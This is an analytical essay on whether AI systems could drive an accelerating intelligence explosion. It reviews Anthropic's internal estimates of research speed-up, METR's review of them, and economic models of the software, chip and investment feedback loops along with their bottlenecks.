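Measuring how much research Claude leads would be more useful here than measuring its share of the code. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027. Even this measure can mislead, because Claude could lead most projects while people kept the few that determine how good the next model is, and a project that Claude leads may still be waiting for compute most of the time.

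### Do people know how much AI helps them?

Several of these figures depend on employees' own estimates, which may be unreliable. In 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and still believed after the trial that it had cut it by 20%.

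The developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to add, and they spent time writing prompts, waiting, and correcting code that was almost right. The tools were also much weaker than today's. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much AI speeds up programming in late 2026. It still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

In February, METR (2026) reported a follow-up with new data on developers' speed. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4% less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The experiment had also become hard to run because some developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to do with AI. Both kinds of selection remove cases in which AI would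 help a lot, so the true speed-up was probably larger.

The original trial gives a rough idea of how much self-reports overstate the speedup from AI. The developers thought AI made them work 1.25 times as fast, but the real figure was 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. The same correction would reduce the March estimate of 4 times to 2.7, and the recent informal reports of 12 times to 8. The error may not stay the same size as the tools improve, but it would have to be much larger than in 2025 to explain away a report of 12 times.

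Answers also depend on how people interpret the question. An employee who says AI makes them four times as productive may mean that last week's work would have taken four weeks without it. But without AI they would have chosen different work, skipping tasks that are worth doing only because AI makes them quick. Redwood Research guessed in the spring that the real labour uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55 times, and that well-informed Anthropic employees would have put it closer to 1.5 than to 4.

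In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the change in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. These numbers are in line with the lower estimates in the uplift table, but the respondents' tools may not have been as good as Anthropic's internal ones.

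Anthropic's earlier surveys had more basic faults. Anthropic used one in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said the report's evidence didn't establish this. The survey had too few participants, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also noted that Anthropic had overlooked a more gradual danger, that AI could speed up AI research substantially before it could automate all of it.

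### A threshold of two

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and that the speed-up plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from compute or other inputs.

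In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company was less confident in this assessment than before.

The private version of the report put the acceleration closer to 2, with a central estimate just below it, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the company had exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

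In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and it says the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's own estimate of the acceleration has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company was above or below 2 in July. Stating publicly that it was below 2 suggested more certainty than Anthropic had.

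By November Anthropic had changed its language, saying in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

Anthropic has commercial reasons both to overstate and to understate its figures. Investors may pay more for a company whose AI is improving itself, and Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic published its unaudited figures on code and productivity within days of filing to go public. But in a risk report, a figure above 2 would mean that the company had crossed its own safety threshold. Keeping details of its methods secret also protects its lead over competitors. These incentives make an outside check more valuable, though they don't show that any of the figures are false.

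METR's assessment is such a check, but the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that remains hidden. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full text, and White (2026) replied for the company on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White said that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make them hard to verify, but declined to share the missing material. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, wrote back the same day. He accepted the case for not publishing commercial secrets and asked to see the unredacted report in confidence by December 11.

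## Models in which software, chips and the economy speed each other up

The evidence from inside Anthropic is mostly about software research. But AI can also help improve chips, and its revenue pays for more of them. A software loop too weak to accelerate by itself might therefore accelerate with better chips and more investment. Two groups of researchers have modelled these loops together.

### Three loops with different delays

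Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and data. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML (which makes the machines that print chips), so the same number of factories can produce better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run more factories and mine the raw materials.

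| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup>-fold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and printing new chips, many months | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold with energy captured on Earth |

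The delay for chip technology looks too short, since most of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips will arrive about two years after tape-out. Each percentage is the chance that progress keeps speeding up once AI does all the work in a loop, assuming regulation, conflict and other human obstacles don't slow it down.

Forethought based the percentages on estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort in each technology. For software, its central estimate is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which makes acceleration about as likely as not.

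Forethought's estimate for chip technology starts from historical data, in which each doubling of all research inputs produced about five doublings of performance per dollar. If thinking accounts for 60% of those inputs, *r* for AI's contribution is about 3. Better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies of them, which might raise *r* to 6. Forethought then reduces it to 4 because engineers have already made the easiest improvements, and somewhat further because some experts think current chip technology is close to its limits.

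The history of chips supports a starting value of about 5, even though economists often use the industry to show that ideas are getting harder to find. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. But over the same four decades, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an *r* of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. It is less clear whether this trend can continue near the limits of the technology, which helps explain why the probability is only 65% when Forethought puts *r* well above 1.

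For chip production, the argument is mainly theoretical. If robots can build everything needed to make chips and more robots, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots pushes *r* above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower *r*, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

When several loops run together, their *r* values add up. Forethought therefore estimates a 75% chance of acceleration from software and chip technology combined, which it calls an AI-technology intelligence explosion, and a 90% chance of a full-stack intelligence explosion, which also includes chip production. If the software and chip technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate alone would already be 82.5%. Forethought's 75% is lower because the loops would tend to fail together. For example, all of them would be weak if greater intelligence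 helped research very little.

The limits in the table are even more uncertain. Forethought assumes that an AI as good as the best people might first take 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, while a person learns with about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching the brain would therefore be a 10<sup>5</sup>-fold gain, and the other 10<sup>7</sup> is a guess about how far software could surpass it. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, software would take 12 years to reach the full 10<sup>12</sup>-fold limit if progress didn't accelerate. For chips, only a hundredfold gain seems possible with current technology. The rest would require chips close to Landauer's limit, the physical minimum of energy that ordinary computing can use.

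How soon superintelligence arrives depends greatly on which feedback loops are strong enough to accelerate progress. In Forethought's gradual scenario, progress accelerates only when all the loops work together, starting at about the pace of 2020–2024. In its bumpy scenario, software quickly improves by a factor of about 1,000, then its progress slows until chips and factories catch up. In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, mostly within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

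Automation would also speed up each loop initially, whether or not the loop later accelerates. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites estimates that software progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast. It also cites interviewees who thought that an AI that designs chips 100 times as fast as people might raise performance per dollar by a factor of 1.5 to 4 within a year. Performance per dollar already grows by 49% a year, so the low end would be no faster than today and the high end would be about 3.5 times as fast.

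### When two weak loops make a strong one

Davidson and the economists Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek later worked out the mathematics behind adding the *r* values. They model a network of research sectors in which better technology in one sector makes research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also funds more research in every sector.

Let *M*<sub>ij</sub> be the percentage by which technology *i* improves faster when technology *j* gets 1% better. These numbers form a table, or matrix, *M*. As Cunningham and colleagues write the condition, growth accelerates without outside help when

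$$\rho(M) > 1$$

where ρ(*M*) is the matrix's dominant eigenvalue. In words, suppose that all the technologies improve together, in the proportions that the network itself tends towards. For every 1% rise in their levels, the speed at which they improve rises by ρ(*M*) percent. If the speeds rise by more than the levels, percentage growth keeps increasing.

Take an invented example with two sectors, software with an *r* of 0.8 and chip technology with an *r* of 0.5. AI does all the research in both. The number of chips is fixed, so the size of the AI workforce depends on how efficient the software is multiplied by how powerful each chip is. If there is no penalty for parallel work, the standard growth equation gives

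$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row is for software research. Software that is 1% better provides 1% more AI researchers, but it also makes the next software ideas 0.25% harder to find, so software research speeds up by only 0.75%. Chips that are 1% better speed it up by 1%. The bottom row is for chip research, which also speeds up by 1% when software is 1% better. Better chips don't speed up chip research, because the larger AI workforce they provide is only enough to offset the next chip ideas being harder to find.

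Each loop alone has a strength below 1 (0.75 for software and 0 for chips), so neither would accelerate by itself. But the dominant eigenvalue of the whole matrix is 1.44, so the two together would. To check this, suppose software gets 1% better and chips get 0.69% better. Software research then speeds up by 1.44% and chip research by 1%, each about 1.44 times the improvement in that technology.

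The effect is easier to see in the time that each doubling of cumulative research effort takes.

| What AI can improve | Growth in AI workforce when cumulative effort doubles | Time for the next doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 1.74 times | 115% |
| Chip technology only | 1.41 times | 141% |
| Both | 2.46 times | 81% |

Each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, and the workforce more than doubles only when AI improves both technologies. This is also why the two *r* values, 0.8 and 0.5, add up to give 1.3, which is above 1.

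The same can happen between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how sharing improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the field, even when no company could achieve this alone. For example, if a 1% improvement at one of six companies later leads to a further 0.6% improvement at that company and 0.1% at each of the other five, the gains shrink within the company but total 1.1% across the field, more than the original 1%. Secrecy about algorithms weakens this effect, while published research and distillation strengthen it.

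### Six years to a singularity

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress. They assumed that AI does all software research and that 5% of the work in other sectors is automated. Within six years, growth in the simulation reached a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output.

Such a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter because hardware research has had such high returns. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research in each sector, and more work on some tasks can partly make up for less on others. The condition for acceleration then becomes

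$$\sum_i f_i\,r_i > 1$$

With Forethought's historical *r* of 5 for chips, automating 5% of chip research adds 0.25. Adding this to a fully automated software loop with an *r* of 0.8 would give a total of 1.05, just above the 1 needed for progress to accelerate. The acceleration would be very slow, so a singularity within six years requires a stronger software loop, faster initial progress or a larger contribution from the rest of the economy.

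The result also depends on AI doing all software research, not just most of it, and METR found that Anthropic has not reached that point.

Tasks that AI can't do matter much more if other tasks can't substitute for them. If 5% of the time on each project is spent on steps that only people can do, research can become at most 20 times as fast. At 2.5%, the limit is 40 times.

Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances quickly enough. If the share of the work left to people halves every year, the maximum speed of research doubles every year. In the standard growth model, doubling research effort at a steady pace gives fast exponential growth, but the growth rate stays constant. For the growth rate to keep rising, each halving has to come sooner than the last, or AI has to take over the remaining steps completely.

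### Does better AI pay for more chips?

In the investment loop, better AI brings in more revenue or attracts more investors, and the developer spends the money on chips to build better AI. This loop doesn't require robots or automated research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it is clearly already happening at individual companies.

Their condition for acceleration adds the investment loop to the software loop. Leaving out data, and using their estimate of 1 for the returns to research, it simplifies to

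$$s + y\,t\,(1 + k) > 1$$

Here *s* is the strength of the software loop, and *y* is the proportional rise in a developer's budget when its models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The number *t* is how strongly the index responds to training compute, and *k* is the share of research spending that goes to compute.

Cunningham and colleagues put *t* at 6.5. They calculate that the software loop would sustain itself if each point made research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, which is probably too high, the gain would be only about 9% per point, which would put *s* at about 0.6.

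With two-thirds of research spending going to compute, the investment loop would make up the difference if each point raised the budget by about 4%. Actual revenue has grown much faster. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. The 16-point gain took over a year, but even if it had all happened in 2025, revenue would have grown by about 10% per point.

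These numbers imply that software and investment together are already strong enough for progress to accelerate, which is more than the evidence supports. Some of the revenue came from people learning to use AI and from better marketing, not from better models. Developers also fund much of their research with investors' money, which may not keep growing with revenue. Most importantly, the formula assumes that each additional dollar buys as much compute as the last.

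The rising growth rate of revenue is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks. According to Todd, OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

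Rental prices suggest that spending more money can't by itself increase the supply of AI computing power fast enough. The cost of renting it had been falling by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. A single company with more revenue can outbid its competitors for chips, but when all of them have more revenue, they still can't buy more chips than the factories make, so part of the extra money only raises prices.

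The loop through the whole economy is much weaker so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. Such small gains can't finance much faster growth in computing.

### The growth of chip supply

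If the chip loops were already accelerating, the supply of computing power should be growing faster each year. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI also sees signs of further slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips enter the sales figures.

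The surge in 2023 is a good example of the investment loop, because the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 led to a rush of orders for Nvidia's H100. But the growth rate then fell, even though AI revenue was growing faster than chip supply. This shows that demand for AI can grow very quickly without making the supply of chips accelerate. It doesn't refute either model, because AI does only a small part of the work in the chip industry.

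Growth in computing power understates the improvement for some uses. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of data and reports, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. The larger figure accounts for memory and communication between chips, and it is more relevant to a future workforce of AI researchers, since those agents would run on such chips. The supply of a single line of chips can also jump. Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, because it shipped 65% more chips and shifted to more powerful ones.

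A dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, so 2.5-fold growth in computing power requires spending to rise by about 68% a year. Epoch AI reports that AI capital spending is already close to $1 trillion a year. After five more years of 68% growth, it would exceed $13 trillion, more than a tenth of today's world economy. Cunningham and colleagues call this problem running out of GDP, and cite forthcoming work on it by Halperin, one of the economists who developed the network model. The economic loop could prevent this only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

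Companies may run short of cash sooner. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or spend savings, so the loop would depend on what investors expect AI to earn.

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips only for a limited time. The compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, twice as fast as the computing power of new chips, so those runs' share of new computing power has doubled every year. At this rate, a developer that used 3% of the world's new chips for training would need all of them after about five years. Epoch AI concludes that for training to keep growing this fast, the world would have to build computing capacity at an accelerating pace,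 which would require dramatic changes in the economy.

Money, the years it takes to build new chip factories, and the electricity needed to run the chips all limit how fast computing power can grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running list of findings, reported in January 2026 that the world's AI power capacity was comparable to the peak power use of New York State.

Politics can slow construction too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Forethought's probabilities don't account for such obstacles, so the chance that progress will accelerate is lower than they indicate.

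### Weak researchers and long delays

Models of this kind usually calculate research effort as the amount of compute times the efficiency of the AI running on it. Tadepalli objects that this treats many weak researchers as a substitute for one brilliant one, implying that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. Tadepalli's alternative separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets done per unit of compute on those tasks, so more compute can't make up for a missing ability.

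Ord, by contrast, argues that progress could be faster than models based on efficiency predict if AI could make itself smarter. These models describe a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion, because they count more researchers of the same ability. This is compatible with Tadepalli's objection, which is serious until AI can do every research task, because millions of copies would all lack the same abilities. After that, Ord's point matters more.

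Ord argues that a minimum delay rules out a singularity, but such a delay still allows an enormous acceleration. In the two-sector example, each doubling of research effort takes 81% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the AI workforce would become infinite after 64 months. If no doubling can take less than three months, the workforce would instead be about 50,000 times its original size by then.

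Delays matter much more for chips. If a design takes two years to reach large-scale use, at most three rounds of improvement fit into the six years of Davidson and colleagues' simulation. A software loop with a three-month delay could complete 24. Most of the early acceleration would therefore have to come from software, and many of the chips that arrived during those six years would come from designs that people and much weaker AI had made before the period began.

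Forethought expects AI to shorten the delays as it improves. Companies would make the quickest improvements first, and the better AI would then help them build and equip factories faster. Forethought cites fruit flies, which can double in number, brains included, within days, as evidence that physics allows much faster production. But AI can shorten the physical delays only after it has improved a great deal through software, so how soon the chip loops speed up depends largely on how far the software loop can get without them.

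## Estimates of whether software improvement alone could sustain itself

Software progress before better chips arrive depends mostly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates when AI does all the research. No company has automated all its research yet, so economists estimate *r* from years in which people did nearly all of it. Most central estimates are a little above 1. But they leave out several things that could hold back a much larger AI workforce, including a shortage of chips for experiments, tasks that only people can do, and work that takes time no matter how many workers there are.

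### Estimating r from past research

The usual method compares how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. When both have grown at steady rates,

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

where *g*<sub>A</sub> is the growth rate of software efficiency and *g*<sub>R</sub> is the growth rate of research effort, both in logarithms. This is the same counting of doublings that gave an *r* of about 5 for chips.

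Ho and Whitfill made this estimate for three subfields of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

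Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, collects earlier Epoch AI estimates, which also cover other kinds of software. The table gives the main results.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
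| Computer vision (earlier estimate) | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (earlier estimate) | 1.6 | – |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems such as 3-SAT | 3.5 | – |

Chess has the best data, because the ratings of chess programs record progress year by year, and it also has the lowest estimate. For the other AI fields, researchers have only an average rate of progress over a decade or so and have to assume that progress was steady.

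Most of the figures for AI measure only how efficiently a model trains, so they miss gains from later fine-tuning and from the programs that surround a model. Forethought estimates that counting these gains might raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that counting new capabilities might raise it by up to another factor of two. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to 0.5 to 2 because the number of chips was growing throughout the period and would be fixed in a software intelligence explosion. These adjustments rest mostly on judgement, and they affect the estimate more than the differences between the measured values do.

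The measure of research effort is also incomplete. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from work on computer vision, so a count of papers on language leaves out some of the effort behind these models. If the missing effort grew more slowly than the effort in the count, the true *r* is higher than the estimate.

The data also give implausible values for the two exponents behind *r*. Chan and colleagues average them across Ho and Whitfill's three subfields and get 1.40 for λ, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. λ should be below 1 because of the penalty for parallel work. With the averaged exponents, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, compared with about 23 months if λ were 1 and *r* stayed the same.

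Ho and Whitfill also measured effort inside one company. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while algorithms in the field became about three times as efficient each year. The estimate of *r* is 1.3 if effort includes only staff, and 0.96 if it also includes compute, weighted at two-thirds (roughly compute's share of research spending). Even for one company over one period, whether *r* is above or below 1 depends on what counts as effort.

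The rate of software progress is even less certain. Using Ho's later best guess of tenfold a year in the same calculation gives an *r* of 2.0, and the ends of his 80% interval give 0.6 and 3.4.

An *r* below 1 would still allow a burst of rapid progress, because full automation would greatly increase research effort at the start. In one of Forethought's examples, *r* is 0.7 and software efficiency doubles in the first month after full automation. Each doubling takes longer than the last, but software becomes about 30 times as efficient within ten months.

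### If experiments run short

Research effort in these estimates includes both people and the compute they used for experiments, and the two grew together. After full automation, the AI workforce could grow very quickly on a fixed stock of chips, so it matters a lot whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether staff and compute are substitutes or complements, using how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If a company responds by using so much more compute per employee that staff get a smaller share of the budget, the two are substitutes. If each employee needs a fixed amount of compute, the company just pays less for it, and the two are complements.

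The companies used far more compute per employee when salaries rose relative to the price of compute. When relative salaries rose by 1%, compute per employee rose by about 2.6%. This elasticity of substitution, 2.58, is well above 1, the threshold between complements and substitutes. On this evidence, a huge AI workforce could make up for a fixed number of chips by choosing and designing its experiments better.

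But a researcher may need an experiment large enough to show what will work in the company's biggest models, and those models kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute. Each unit of compute had become cheaper, but a near-frontier experiment had become more expensive, even relative to salaries, because it needed many more units. Companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute. If they could have replaced these experiments with staff, they should have done so as the experiments became more expensive. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

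Better algorithms don't necessarily end a shortage of compute for experiments. If a new method halves the compute that a given model needs, a company can run twice as many of its old experiments. But if it uses the saving to train a stronger model on the same chips, each experiment at close to that model's scale takes as much compute as before.

The data behind the second result are very weak. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. The assumed ratio may also be far off, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times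 as much compute as final training. The error would do little harm if it were constant, but nobody knows whether the true ratio stayed the same.

Between these extremes, even mild complementarity puts a ceiling on research speed. If labour and experiments start with equal weights and the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1, an unlimited supply of researchers can speed up research by at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

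The ceiling is 2 times at σ = 0.5, 4 times at 0.67, and 32 times at 0.83. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a value of σ close to the last of these and gets a limit of about 30 times. In the comments, he accepts a good objection to lower values. The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two were strong complements, whichever was scarcer should have stopped progress long ago. He adds that the objection is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

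At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but extra labour counts only in proportion to its weight in research, so the loop accelerates only if *r* multiplied by that weight is above 1. Ho and Whitfill put labour's weight at about a third, and multiplying by it brings all their estimates of *r* below 1.

| How labour and compute combine | Language models | Computer vision | OpenAI's staff and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
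| Labour can replace compute | 1.89 | 1.26 | 0.96 |
| σ = 1, labour's weight one-half | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| σ = 1, labour's weight one-third | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Experiments must grow with the largest models | Ceiling on research speed | Ceiling on research speed | Ceiling on research speed |

The assumption about compute therefore matters more than the choice between the historical estimates. Only the top row has any values above 1.

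Forethought suggests that AI could get around part of the compute shortage by catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it as soon as the result is clear, and getting more out of the data. AI could also shift to work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts and better programs around a finished model. How much this helps depends on whether the improvements that take little compute are also the valuable ones. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic changes that help most at large scale are the ones that take the most compute to find and test. The Transformer, whose advantage over older networks grew with scale, fits this pattern.

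Ho and Whitfill think the best way forward is to run experiments on the research process. A company could randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers. This would directly measure what Whitfill and Wu had to infer from salaries and chip prices, although only a few companies could afford a test at the scale of the largest models.

### Tasks that only people can do

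Estimates of *r* usually apply to the case where AI does all of the research. Tadepalli's October 2026 model instead addresses whether automation is advancing fast enough for progress to accelerate while people still do part of the work.

The model treats AI research as a large collection of tasks that all contribute to the result. AI can do a share α of them, and people do the rest. Let *L* be the number of human researchers, and let *X* be the amount of work that AI can do on the available chips, measured in equivalent researchers. Total research output is then at most

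$$\min\left(L + X,\ \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}\right)$$

where σ now measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Tadepalli's main estimate for it is 0.61.

The second term is the limit set by human work. If AI can do half of the tasks, even an infinite AI workforce would speed up research by a factor of only about 6, and if it can do 90%, the limit is a factor of about 370. The first term is the limit set by chips. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to another 1,000. If its AI learned overnight to do every remaining task, total output would at most double, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks.

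Capability, which here is α, must therefore rise quickly enough that people don't hold up the work, and efficiency, the work done per unit of compute, must rise quickly enough to expand the AI workforce. Tadepalli gives each its own version of *r*, and progress accelerates only if both are above 1.

#### Capability

There is no complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Longer tasks make up a smaller share of all work, and Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work people still do. If people still had to do half of the work, one doubling would cut their share to 20% and another to 8%.

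About 46% of the growth in time horizon came from software and the rest from more training compute. After removing the part due to compute, Tadepalli gets capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

This result still holds if either of its two most doubtful inputs is made more pessimistic, but not if both are. The figure of 60% comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead, each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work, and the returns fall to about 1.4. They fall to about the same level if extra work on one task can't make up at all for too little work on another. With both changes, they fall to 0.5.

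A deeper problem is that the model measures a task's difficulty only by its length. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, whereas a researcher also has to choose the question. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days, even though, judging by its time horizon, it should manage many tasks of that length.

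Anthropic has published a more direct measure, the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, so the share that needs closer human involvement fell by a quarter in five months. Tadepalli's figures predict a fall of about two-thirds over the same period. Putting the slower rate into the formula, with the same 46% for software, gives capability returns of about 0.96. This comparison is rough, because companies take time to start using what their models can do, and the first 26% is weak evidence of how quickly AI will take over the last tasks. Still, it suggests that capability returns are less comfortably above the threshold than the figure of 3.45 implies.

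#### Efficiency

Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns is only 1.07. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, and staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. If the returns fell by just over 6%, they would be below 1.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew random values for all the inputs 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws, only the capability return was in 37%, only the efficiency return was in 7%, and neither was in the remaining 7%. The 49% depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs, so Tadepalli warns against treating it as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress matters most. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% in the fastest fifth did. Knowing this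 rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

The rate is so uncertain because the several ways to measure it measure different things. The table shows the efficiency returns that each of Tadepalli's four sources would give alone.

| Measure of efficiency progress | Growth a year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, leaving out cheaper chips | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
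| Compute to train a language model to fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Innovations that help equally at every scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 |

The compute needed to run AI models is closest to the quantity used in the model of software progress, because it determines how many AI researchers can run on the same chips. But the estimate comes from a few open models over about a year and a half, and its 90% interval implies returns between 0.5 and 2.2.

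The last row is so low because it leaves out changes whose benefits grow with scale, such as the Transformer. If compute stopped growing, these changes would stop becoming more valuable, so the higher rates probably overstate how fast progress would continue. However, a new architecture can bring a large gain even at a fixed scale, so 0.10 is too pessimistic. The right figure for a fixed stock of chips lies somewhere between, and historical data from a period of rapidly growing compute can't show where.

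Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, so the 49% does not account for the problem that Whitfill and Wu studied. In the other direction, the model does not separately include AI with much better research judgement than any person. Such AI could speed up progress by picking better experiments.

### Training runs and work that has to happen in order

Even if AI can do every task, a company may have to wait months for each training run to finish before the new model can do any research.

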